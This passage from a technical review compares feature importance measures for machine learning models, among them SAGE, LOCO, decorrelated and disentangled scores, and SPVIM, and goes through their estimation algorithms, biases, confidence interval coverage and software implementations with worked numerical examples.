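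The term $(x_1 - x_2)(x_3 - x_4)$ can distort the scores more. Its standard deviation is only 0.0001 on real data, so even with 7,000 training cases its coefficient has a standard error of about 12. A coefficient of 12 would hardly affect predictions on real data, but it would add 144 to the loss when only $X_1$ and $X_3$ are known. The model's total predictive power, which the scores divide among the features, is only about 3. Such losses partly cancel over all possible orders, but in a sample of orders they can easily be much larger than the true scores. Since the scores still add up to about 3, any large negative scores must be offset by large positive ones.

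The forest avoids this problem because its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so it cannot have huge opposing coefficients. The linear model's high $R^2$ on new data did not rule out the problem, because the test data contained the same near-copies.

### The feature alone, or the feature last

Analysts with one specific question can use a single contribution instead of the SAGE average. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend a feature's predictive power on its own for screening, for judging a cheap measurement, or for finding a substitute when not all features are available. They recommend LOCO for deciding whether an extra measurement is worth collecting. In their interaction example, where no feature is useful on its own, the LOCO scores at a correlation of 0.8 are 0.36 for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for the proxy $Q$.

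For the two-input linear model, the predictive power of $X_1$ alone and its LOCO score are

$$(b_1 + r\,b_2)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad b_1^2(1 - r^2).$$

The conditional SAGE value is the average of the two.

LOCO retrains the model without the feature, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues emphasize that several other procedures estimate the same quantity under squared error. For an optimal model, conditional removal of the feature gives the same score as retraining, and so does half the rise in loss from conditional permutation. The procedures differ in computing time and estimation error, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend choosing the population quantity first and then the procedure.

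Ewald and colleagues apply LOCO to 731 days of bicycle rental records. For a random forest with an $R^2$ of 0.90, LOCO and ordinary permutation ranked the features differently. From the non-zero LOCO scores, they conclude that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are each associated with rentals given all the other features. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because it depends on the forest and every retrained forest being optimal.

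They consider even marginal removal of all but one feature needlessly complicated for detecting association alone. A model with one input, or an ordinary test of independence, does this with less computation.

### Removing the effect of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman object to both LOCO and Shapley values because correlation among the features changes the scores even when the relation between features and target stays the same. They propose three axioms for a measure that avoids this:

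- A feature's importance is zero exactly when the best prediction is not a function of it.
- Importance may depend on the feature's own distribution and on the joint distribution of the others, but not on how the two are related.
- In a linear model, importance is the squared coefficient.

Decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three. It is the LOCO score a feature would have if it were independent of the other features and the target's relation to the features stayed the same, divided by the feature's variance. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) introduced the score and also argues that Shapley values do not solve the problem, because they only average LOCO over many smaller models.

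Dividing by the variance makes the score depend on the features' units. Recording height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its squared coefficient by 10,000, so these scores, unlike SAGE values, can be meaningfully compared only after standardizing the features.

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation, like marginal removal, uses off-support inputs. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the target was $5W$ plus noise, and another feature was $3W^2$ plus noise. The decorrelated score was far too low because the estimate relied on regions with almost no data. They call the correction "a Faustian bargain" and recommend a simpler measure, which divides ordinary LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. This measure also gives the squared coefficient in a linear model and avoids most of the extrapolation, but correlation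 can still affect it in non-linear models.

When features are exact duplicates, a confidence interval for the decorrelated score would be infinitely long. Verdinelli and Wasserman think this is appropriate, because the importance of one duplicate is unknown. Conditional SAGE splits the credit equally between duplicates, so its values don't show this uncertainty.

### Disentangled importance

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proposes a method for sharing credit among correlated features. The method converts the features into independent hidden variables and calculates a LOCO score for each hidden variable. It then divides the credit among the original features according to how strongly each feature changes with each hidden variable.

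For normally distributed features and a linear model, one natural conversion uses the square root of the correlation matrix. With two features, its diagonal entries $p$ and off-diagonal entries $q$ satisfy $p^2 + q^2 = 1$ and $2pq = r$. The hidden variables have importances $(pb_1 + qb_2)^2$ and $(qb_1 + pb_2)^2$, so the disentangled score of $X_1$ is

$$p^2(pb_1 + qb_2)^2 + q^2(qb_1 + pb_2)^2 = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2 + \tfrac12 r^2(b_2^2 - b_1^2).$$

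This is exactly the conditional SAGE value. All the measures can now be compared on the same model, with $r = 0.8$ and the score of $X_1$ given before that of $X_2$:

| Measure | $b = (2, 0)$ | $b = (2, 1)$ | $b = (1, -0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive power alone | 4 and 2.56 | 7.84 and 6.76 | 0.13 and 0 |
| LOCO | 1.44 and 0 | 1.44 and 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.23 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 4 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 0.64 |
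| Conditional SAGE | 2.72 and 1.28 | 4.64 and 3.56 | 0.24 and 0.12 |
| Disentangled | 2.72 and 1.28 | 4.64 and 3.56 | 0.24 and 0.12 |
| Marginal SAGE | 4 and 0 | 5.6 and 2.6 | 0.36 and 0 |

The last column shows the earlier model of weight and height. Height is uncorrelated with the target and has a marginal score of zero, but a model without it would be much less accurate. This is visible only in the measures that score height after weight is known, while keeping the relation between the two intact, or that report height's coefficient.

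With three or more features, disentangled and conditional scores generally differ, though sometimes only slightly. For example, if three features have pairwise correlations of 0.5 and the model uses only one of them, the disentangled method gives each unused feature 10.2 per cent of the credit, and conditional SAGE gives each 9.7 per cent.

The choice of hidden variables can matter more. As $r$ approaches 1 with coefficients of 2 and 1, each feature's score approaches 4.5 under the formula above. For exact duplicates, Du and colleagues instead use the shared value as one hidden variable and unrelated noise as the other, which gives each feature a score of 9. They accept that the method defines a family of measures and that analysts must report the conversion they used.

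Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticize disentangled importance for inflating the scores of irrelevant features and producing many false discoveries. Du and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is the wrong test, because a high score means that a feature carries a predictive signal, possibly one it shares with other features, not that a model needs it. This defence is sound as far as it goes, but it means that the scores don't help someone decide which features to keep.

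### Why the scores do not select features

Analysts often keep the features with the highest Shapley values and discard the rest. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses toy examples to show that the Shapley axioms may work against the goals of selection. Selection requires finding the best set of features, whereas the axioms specify how to divide a total among them. Covert and colleagues note that selection methods have counterparts to the symmetry and dummy conditions but apparently none to efficiency or additivity, and that the remaining conditions do not determine a unique method.

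Suppose the model with weight and height gains a third feature, exercise. Exercise is independent of both, with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.4. The analyst can keep only two of the three features and will retrain the model.

| Feature | Marginal SAGE | Conditional SAGE | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Height | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Exercise | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

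Weight and exercise score highest on both kinds of SAGE value, and a model retrained on those two features has a predictive power of 0.29. A model retrained on weight and height would reach 0.36. Height is very useful alongside weight but nearly useless without it, and SAGE values obscure this because they average over coalitions of features.

LOCO picks the right pair here, but it fails if the table contains weight twice. Each copy then scores zero, and keeping the top two features leaves height and exercise, with a predictive power of 0.16. Removing one feature at a time and recalculating after each removal would prevent this mistake. When there are few candidates, the analyst can retrain the model on each subset and compare the losses on new data.

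Even a correct ranking does not show how many features to keep. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that keeping the top $k$ features does not control the number of false discoveries, and they recommend combining a suitable measure with a formal test of conditional independence.

### Why the scores are not causal effects

A symptom can be an excellent predictor of a disease even when treating the symptom does not affect the disease. Suppose the disease's severity $Y$ has variance 1 and the symptom is $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The best prediction is half the symptom's value, with a predictive power of 0.5. If the symptom is the only feature, its marginal SAGE, conditional SAGE and LOCO scores are all 0.5, even though suppressing the symptom would not change the severity.

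A feature that affects the target can also score zero. In the earlier chain, where $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$ and $X_3$ influences the target, raising $X_1$ by one unit raises the target by one unit. But the optimal model uses only $X_3$, so the LOCO and marginal scores of $X_1$ are both zero. Its conditional score is 1/3, which also differs from the size of the effect. If the arrows between the features were reversed and the joint distribution stayed the same, all the scores would be unchanged, but $X_1$ would have no effect on the target.

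The causal argument for marginal removal and the causal Shapley values described earlier both concern the model's output, not the patient. Sarpong and Commey observe that researchers rarely state the assumptions that would make an attribution causal, and that those assumptions hold even more rarely. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for calculating importance scores, includes the same warning about loss-based measures. A doctor who wants to know what to treat needs an experiment, or enough causal knowledge to estimate a treatment's effect from existing records.

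## Computing the scores and measuring their error

The examples so far were small enough to work out by hand. With dozens of features there are too many coalitions to evaluate, so software estimates SAGE values by random sampling. More computation reduces some of the resulting errors, but not all.

### The permutation algorithm

The algorithm that Covert and colleagues proposed starts by calculating the model's average prediction over the dataset. It then repeats the following steps many times:

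1. Pick a random case from the test data and a random order of the features.
2. Calculate the loss of the average prediction on that case.
3. Reveal the next feature in the order. Draw $m$ sets of values for the features still missing, run the model on each set and average the predictions.
4. Calculate the loss of this new average, and credit the feature with the drop in loss since the previous step.
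5. Return to step 3 until no features are missing.

A feature's estimated score is its average credit over all repetitions. The removal rule affects only step 3, where it determines whether the draws depend on the features already revealed.

Suppose the algorithm picks a tall, heavy patient whose true blood pressure is 150, and reveals height, then weight. The average prediction of 125 has a squared error of 625. Revealing height changes the prediction to 136 under conditional removal, which lowers the loss to 196, so height gets 429. Revealing weight then changes the prediction to 140 and lowers the loss to 100, so weight gets 96. In the opposite order, weight would get 481 and height 44. These numbers are far from the true scores of 68.5 and 116.5, so the algorithm needs many repetitions.

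With ten features, 1,000 repetitions and 100 draws, the calculation takes 10 × 1,000 × 100 = 1 million predictions. An efficient program needs only 901,000, because the last step of each repetition has no missing features to draw and needs only one prediction. *xplainfi* describes a variant that applies each order to every test case. It evaluates 1 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,001 coalitions, which takes about a billion predictions with 1,000 test cases and 100 draws per case. Ten features form only 1,024 different coalitions, so a program that evaluated each of them once would need about a tenth as many predictions and would not have to sample orders.

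For a fixed number of predictions, using a new case for every order works better than trying many orders on the same case, because repeating a case averages out the effect of the order but not the differences between cases. Covert and colleagues found that explaining each case separately and then averaging the local scores took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their algorithm to reach the same values. They concede that the gap would narrow if each local explanation could be less precise.

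### When to stop

The variance of each estimate falls in proportion to the number of repetitions $n$. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s credit across repetitions, its standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$. The algorithm stops when the largest standard error is a small fraction $t$ of the range of the scores:

$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt n} < t\,\Big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\Big).$$

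With $t = 0.01$ and scores ranging from 0 to 4, every standard error must be below 0.04. If the most variable credit has a standard deviation of 4, this takes 10,000 repetitions, and halving $t$ would quadruple that number.

The rule works badly when all the features are equally important, as in the earlier example of two coins that are informative only together. The estimated range of the scores is then pure sampling noise and shrinks as fast as the standard errors do, so the algorithm would practically never stop. Setting a maximum number of repetitions solves this.

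### Too few draws inside the loss

The standard errors don't reveal a bias that arises in step 3. An average of $m$ random predictions varies from one set of draws to the next, and squared error penalizes that variation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \bar f_m)^2\big] = (y - f_S)^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m}.$$

Here $\bar f_m$ is the average of the draws, $f_S$ is the exact restricted prediction and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the individual predictions. In the blood-pressure example with conditional removal, this variance is 64 when only height is known and 16 when only weight is known. Using four draws therefore adds 16 to the loss for height alone and 4 to the loss for weight alone, but does not change the losses with no features or with both features, so the score of height falls from 68.5 to 62.5 and the score of weight rises from 116.5 to 122.5.

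The total is still 185, so checking that the scores add up would not reveal the problem. In general, under conditional removal and squared error, the bias in a feature's score is

$$\frac{\text{its Shapley effect} - \text{the average Shapley effect}}{m},$$

where the Shapley effect is the feature's share of the variance of the predictions. Features that move the predictions more than average score too high, and an irrelevant feature gets a slightly negative score. More repetitions only make the estimates settle more firmly on the wrong values. With 100 draws, though, the error in this example is just 0.24.

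Gnasso removes the bias without extra draws by splitting the existing draws into two independent batches. If the batch averages are $a$ and $b$, the estimated loss is $(y-a)(y-b)$ instead of a squared difference. Because the batches are independent, the expected value of the product is exactly $(y-f_S)^2$. For the tall patient with a pressure of 150, suppose the two batches average 130 and 140. The product is 20 × 10 = 200, while squaring the error of the combined average, 135, gives 225. The exact loss is 196. Unlike a squared error, the product can be negative for an individual case, but the average over many cases is correct.

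Gnasso credits Whitehouse and others with independently developing the same kind of correction for marginal scores. The correction relies on the form of squared error. Too few draws also inflate cross-entropy on average, but a simple product cannot correct the logarithm of an average, so the usual remedy is to take more draws.

### Drawing from conditional distributions

Step 3 is harder under conditional removal, which needs a model of how the features depend on one another.

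| Method | How it handles missing features | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Treats all features as jointly normal | Numerical features and one form of dependence only |
| Gaussian copula | Keeps each feature's own distribution, but links them as if they were normal | Can miss unusual forms of dependence |
| Vine copula | Builds the joint distribution from pairs of features | Slow with many features |
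| Conditional inference trees | Draw from cases with similar known values | Need enough similar cases |
| Adversarial random forest | Estimates the joint distribution with a forest | More time and memory |
| Surrogate model | Predicts the restricted model's output directly | Adds its own prediction error |

The Gaussian method requires only the features' means, variances and correlations. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.8 and the known one equals 1, the method draws the other from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. A copula describes the dependence between features separately from their individual distributions, which helps when a feature such as income is heavily skewed. According to Gnasso, the calculation with vine copulas is immediate for eight features, practical for dozens and computationally demanding for around 100.

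Trees and adversarial random forests can handle tables that mix numbers and categories. *xplainfi* demonstrates an adversarial random forest on penguin data. For a bird from Dream island weighing 4,650 grams, the forest drew a replacement weight of 3,989 grams, based on the island, the bill length and the other recorded features. The package also offers knockoffs, but only for methods that replace one feature at a time, which excludes SAGE.

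Two programs can give different results even when they nominally use the same sampler. *xplainfi*'s developers compared it with the Python package fippy on bicycle rental data, using a Gaussian sampler in both. The conditional SAGE values differed for some features, which the developers attribute to small differences between the samplers combined with categories coded as integers. A Gaussian distribution poorly describes a column that contains only zeros and ones.

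A surrogate model can be trained to reproduce the original model's predictions while some features are hidden, which avoids the need to draw values for those features. It can learn the conditional average this way because, of all models that use only the visible features, the conditional average is closest to the original. This removes the bias from having too few draws. But if the surrogate's predictions differ from the true conditional averages, the scores will have errors that running the computation longer does not fix.

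Tabular foundation models may make this easier. These large pretrained networks take a labelled table as part of their input and predict new rows without further training. In principle, an analyst could give such a network only the known columns, with the original model's predictions as labels, and repeat this for each coalition. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen cite work from 2024 and 2026 that uses these networks to calculate Shapley values, including conditional ones.

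### Skipping contributions that should be zero

Conditional sampling is slow, and d-SAGE, introduced in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023), avoids some of it. The method uses the earlier result that, in an optimal model, a feature contributes nothing to a coalition if it is independent of the target given that coalition. d-SAGE first learns a graph of the dependencies among the features and the target. Before each evaluation, it checks the graph, and if the graph implies this independence, it records a contribution of zero and skips the sampling.

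In the earlier chain, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the target. This means $X_1$ adds nothing once $X_2$ or $X_3$ is known, and $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_3$ is known. The six possible orders contain 18 steps, and d-SAGE can skip 7 of them, or 39 per cent.

Luther and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated datasets with 10 to 100 variables. Learning the graph from 10,000 cases took between 0.06 and 40 seconds, which was negligible compared with the running time of SAGE. The running time fell by roughly the share of steps that the graph allowed them to skip. For the sparsest graphs and linear models, the five largest scores in each dataset typically changed by less than 1 per cent. The learned graphs contained almost no false independencies, and failing to detect a true independence only makes the computation slower than necessary.

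The result on real data is less reassuring. The researchers predicted nicotine use from 12 features for 1,885 people, and five ordinary SAGE runs took about 12 hours. The graph implied that about 38 per cent of the contributions were zero. They got the new scores by replacing those contributions with zeros in the stored results, so the time saved by skipping them is a projection. Most scores barely changed, but the score for education, one of the important features, fell by about a third. Either the graph contained a false independence or the logistic regression was not optimal, and the result doesn't show which. The researchers recommend calculating a sample of the skipped contributions, which would at least show whether they are close to zero.

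### Three errors in one example

A SAGE estimate can be wrong because of too few samples, a wrong conditional distribution or a model that isn't optimal. The error from each source can be calculated exactly for the blood-pressure example.

| Situation | Height | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional scores, optimal model | 68.5 | 116.5 | 185 |
| Four draws per average | 62.5 | 122.5 | 185 |
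| Sampler assumes a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 65.1 | 119.9 | 185 |
| Sampler assumes independence | 55 | 130 | 185 |
| Model exaggerates the effect of weight by half | 64 | 96 | 160 |

More draws would correct the second row but would not help in the third and fourth, because the algorithm would converge to the scores for the wrong distribution. The fourth row contains the marginal scores.

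The last row is an error only if the clinic wants to learn about the data rather than its own model. In that case, the remedy is a better model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call this model error and distinguish it from estimation error, which comes from measuring the fitted model's scores with limited data and computation.

### Confidence intervals and their coverage

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true score in 95 per cent of repeated studies, a frequency called its coverage. Covert and colleagues calculated intervals from the spread of credits across repetitions, but *xplainfi* leaves them out because their coverage is unclear.

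In September 2026, Gnasso proposed intervals for conditional scores and tested their coverage. The procedure splits the data into three parts and draws replacement values for each part from a copula fitted to the other two. It then calculates a local score for each case from 30 random orders, using 20 draws per average and the two-batch correction. The mean of the local scores is the estimate, and their spread gives the standard error.

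The test model was $2X_1 + X_2 + X_3$, with two further features that it does not use. With 500 cases and independent, normally distributed features, the coverage for the five features was between 0.91 and 0.96 over 100 simulated datasets. Replacing the fitted copula with the true distribution made no noticeable difference. Gnasso then introduced a correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, using 60 datasets for each value:

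| Correlation | Coverage for $X_1$ | Coverage for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

More data made the problem worse. In a separate run at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for $X_1$ fell from 0.76 with 500 cases to 0.46 with 2,000. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual spread of the estimates fell only from 0.51 to 0.46.

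Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when two features nearly determine each other. A simpler explanation is that there were too few orders. At this correlation, $X_1$ contributes 8.41 if it comes before $X_2$ and 0.76 if it comes after. The printed formula suggests that all the cases in one part of the data share the same 30 orders. If so, each estimate depends on just 90 orders. Chance differences in how many of them put $X_1$ before $X_2$ then give the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.40, regardless of the number of cases. Combining this with the reported standard errors gives a predicted spread of 0.50 with 500 cases and 0.43 with 2,000, close to what Gnasso observed.

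Gnasso tested using more orders and found no effect, but only with independent features, for which the order makes no difference in a linear model. Drawing new orders for each case should largely fix the problem, as should pairing every order with its reverse, which guarantees that $X_1$ precedes $X_2$ exactly half the time. Gnasso instead recommends scoring highly correlated features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

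Another simulation tested the effect of assuming the wrong copula. $X_1$ and $X_2$ were much more strongly dependent at low values than at high ones, but the procedure assumed the symmetric dependence of a normal distribution. Coverage was 0.80 for $X_1$ and 0.88 for $X_2$, and Gnasso attributes the low coverage to the wrong copula. But the two features were about as strongly dependent overall as normal features with a correlation of 0.87, and coverage was even lower, at 0.73 and 0.68, with the right copula and a correlation of 0.9. The wrong-copula simulation therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall the copula caused.

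These are also intervals for Shapley effects rather than ordinary SAGE values, because the loss compares restricted predictions with $f(X)$ instead of $Y$. A feature that only adds errors, like the coin-toss bug, would therefore get an interval well above zero. Gnasso applied the method to gradient-boosting models of concrete strength and Californian house prices, and all eight features were statistically significant in both. This shows that each feature carries information about the model's predictions, but not that any of them made the predictions more accurate.

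An interval for a fixed model also leaves out the variation between training runs. *xplainfi* can refit the model on repeated random splits of the data and calculate intervals that account for the overlap between the splits. Its developers call this experimental for methods other than permutation importance.

### Recovering known scores

In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well different types of model recover the true importance of features in simulated data. They compared two tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three versions of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net, a linear model. All features were normally distributed, and correlations within pairs of features were 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Training sets had 200 or 1,000 cases. They ran 50 replications of each setting.

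The study computed SAGE values only for tables with 10 features because larger tables required too much computation. Each coalition was evaluated on 128 test cases with 64 draws per case, so even the minimum of 128 orders took about 10 million predictions per model. Of the 10 features, two were signals, one partly duplicated a signal, one was an unused proxy and six were irrelevant. The draws came from the true conditional distribution, so the study does not measure the error from estimating that distribution.

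The table shows the average rank correlation between estimated and true scores for the four relevant features. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Model | Linear outcome | Nonlinear outcome | Interaction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| LightGBM | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| CatBoost | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
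| Elastic net | 0.77 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

Swapping two adjacent features in an otherwise perfect ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The correlations of about 0.8 for nonlinear outcomes are therefore respectable, but they are based on only four features.

Most models did worse on the linear outcome, although it is the easiest to predict, probably because its true scores are harder to tell apart. At a correlation of 0.9, the definitions give scores of 0.595 for the signal with a proxy, 0.405 for the proxy and 0.475 for each of the other two features. Small errors can change this order, and any estimate will break the tie between the last two.

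The errors in the sizes of the scores help show where the inaccuracy comes from. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen scaled each set of scores so that their absolute values summed to 1, then calculated the root-mean-square difference from the true values. For the linear outcome, this error was between 0.044 and 0.047 for all six models, although some predicted much better than others, so the main source of error was probably the limited number of test cases and draws. When the outcome depended only on interactions, the error was about 0.06 for the foundation models and CatBoost, 0.07 for LightGBM, 0.08 for XGBoost and 0.24 for the elastic net. The elastic net cannot represent an interaction between two features unless someone adds their product as a column, so more precise sampling would not have helped it.

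### Averaging models before scoring them

The earlier one-feature linear model shows why analysts who want to reduce model error should average several models' predictions rather than their scores. The feature equals 1 or −1, and its correct coefficient is 3. One fitted model has a coefficient of 1 and another has 5. Each gives the feature a SAGE value of 5, so the average score is also 5. But a model that averages the two predictions has a coefficient of 3, which gives the correct score of 9.

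Paillard and colleagues split the error of their simulated estimates into bias (systematic error) and variance (random error). Averaging the separate scores sometimes reduced the variance more than averaging predictions did, but it left a large bias. Averaging predictions helped most when each model was trained on a different random sample of the data, because such models make less similar mistakes.

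They also predicted body mass index for 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, using 50 blood proteins selected from 2,922. Ten models had an average $R^2$ of 0.54, while the model that averaged their predictions reached 0.62. The averaged model's LOCO scores gave more weight to two proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, that earlier research had linked to insulin and body fat. This agreement is only indirect evidence that the scores are accurate, because nobody knows the true scores.

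A bank auditing the one model it uses should still compute the scores for that model, because the averaged model may not make the same mistakes.

### A measure for the population

In 2020, Brian Williamson and Jean Feng proposed the Shapley Population Variable Importance Measure (SPVIM), which doesn't depend on any particular trained model. In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's formula, SPVIM is the Shapley value of universal predictive power, which uses the best possible predictions from each coalition of features. In the blood pressure example, SPVIM is 68.5 for height and 116.5 for weight, even if the clinic's own model exaggerates the effect of weight.

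Other papers describe SPVIM differently. Gnasso says that Williamson and Feng's framework samples features in a way closely tied to the marginal interpretation. *xplainfi* reports that the method fits a new model for each coalition it evaluates, then estimates the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. The second description matches the formula, which doesn't replace missing features with sampled values. For an optimal model under squared error or cross-entropy, SPVIM equals the conditional SAGE value, so it is much closer to conditional removal than to marginal removal.

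Refitting needs no conditional sampler, but every refitted model has its own errors. In a 2023 framework, Williamson and others proved that confidence intervals for refitting-based measures are valid if, among other conditions, the models' prediction error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. Paillard and colleagues doubt that the error of flexible models usually shrinks this fast. They cite theory in which the error of neural networks with $d$ features shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With 20 features, a thousand times as much data would then reduce the error by at most 27 per cent, while a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ would reduce it by 82 per cent. They concede that the theory may underestimate how fast the error shrinks when the data have a simpler underlying structure.

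### What existing software computes

The word "SAGE" in a paper does not reveal which removal rule the researchers used, because packages differ.

| Package | Removal rule | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| sage (Python, the original implementation) | Marginal, unless the user supplies a surrogate model | Loss |
| fippy (Python) | Marginal or conditional | Loss |
| xplainfi (R) | Marginal or conditional | Loss |
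| vimp (R) | Refitting for each coalition | Predictive performance |
| TreeSHAP | Marginal by default in recent releases | Single predictions |
| shapr (R and Python) | Conditional | Single predictions |

This list combines the software survey in *xplainfi* with Gnasso's description of TreeSHAP and shapr.

Packages can also disagree when they apply the same rule. The developers of *xplainfi* compared it with two other packages for marginal SAGE, *fippy* and *sage*. All three gave similar results on simulated data with two correlated features. On the bicycle rental data, *xplainfi* and *fippy* still agreed, but *sage* produced a different pattern of scores. In those tests, *sage* sampled coalitions and estimated the scores by weighted regression instead of following random orders. Both methods should converge to the same values, so the comparison doesn't establish why the scores differed.
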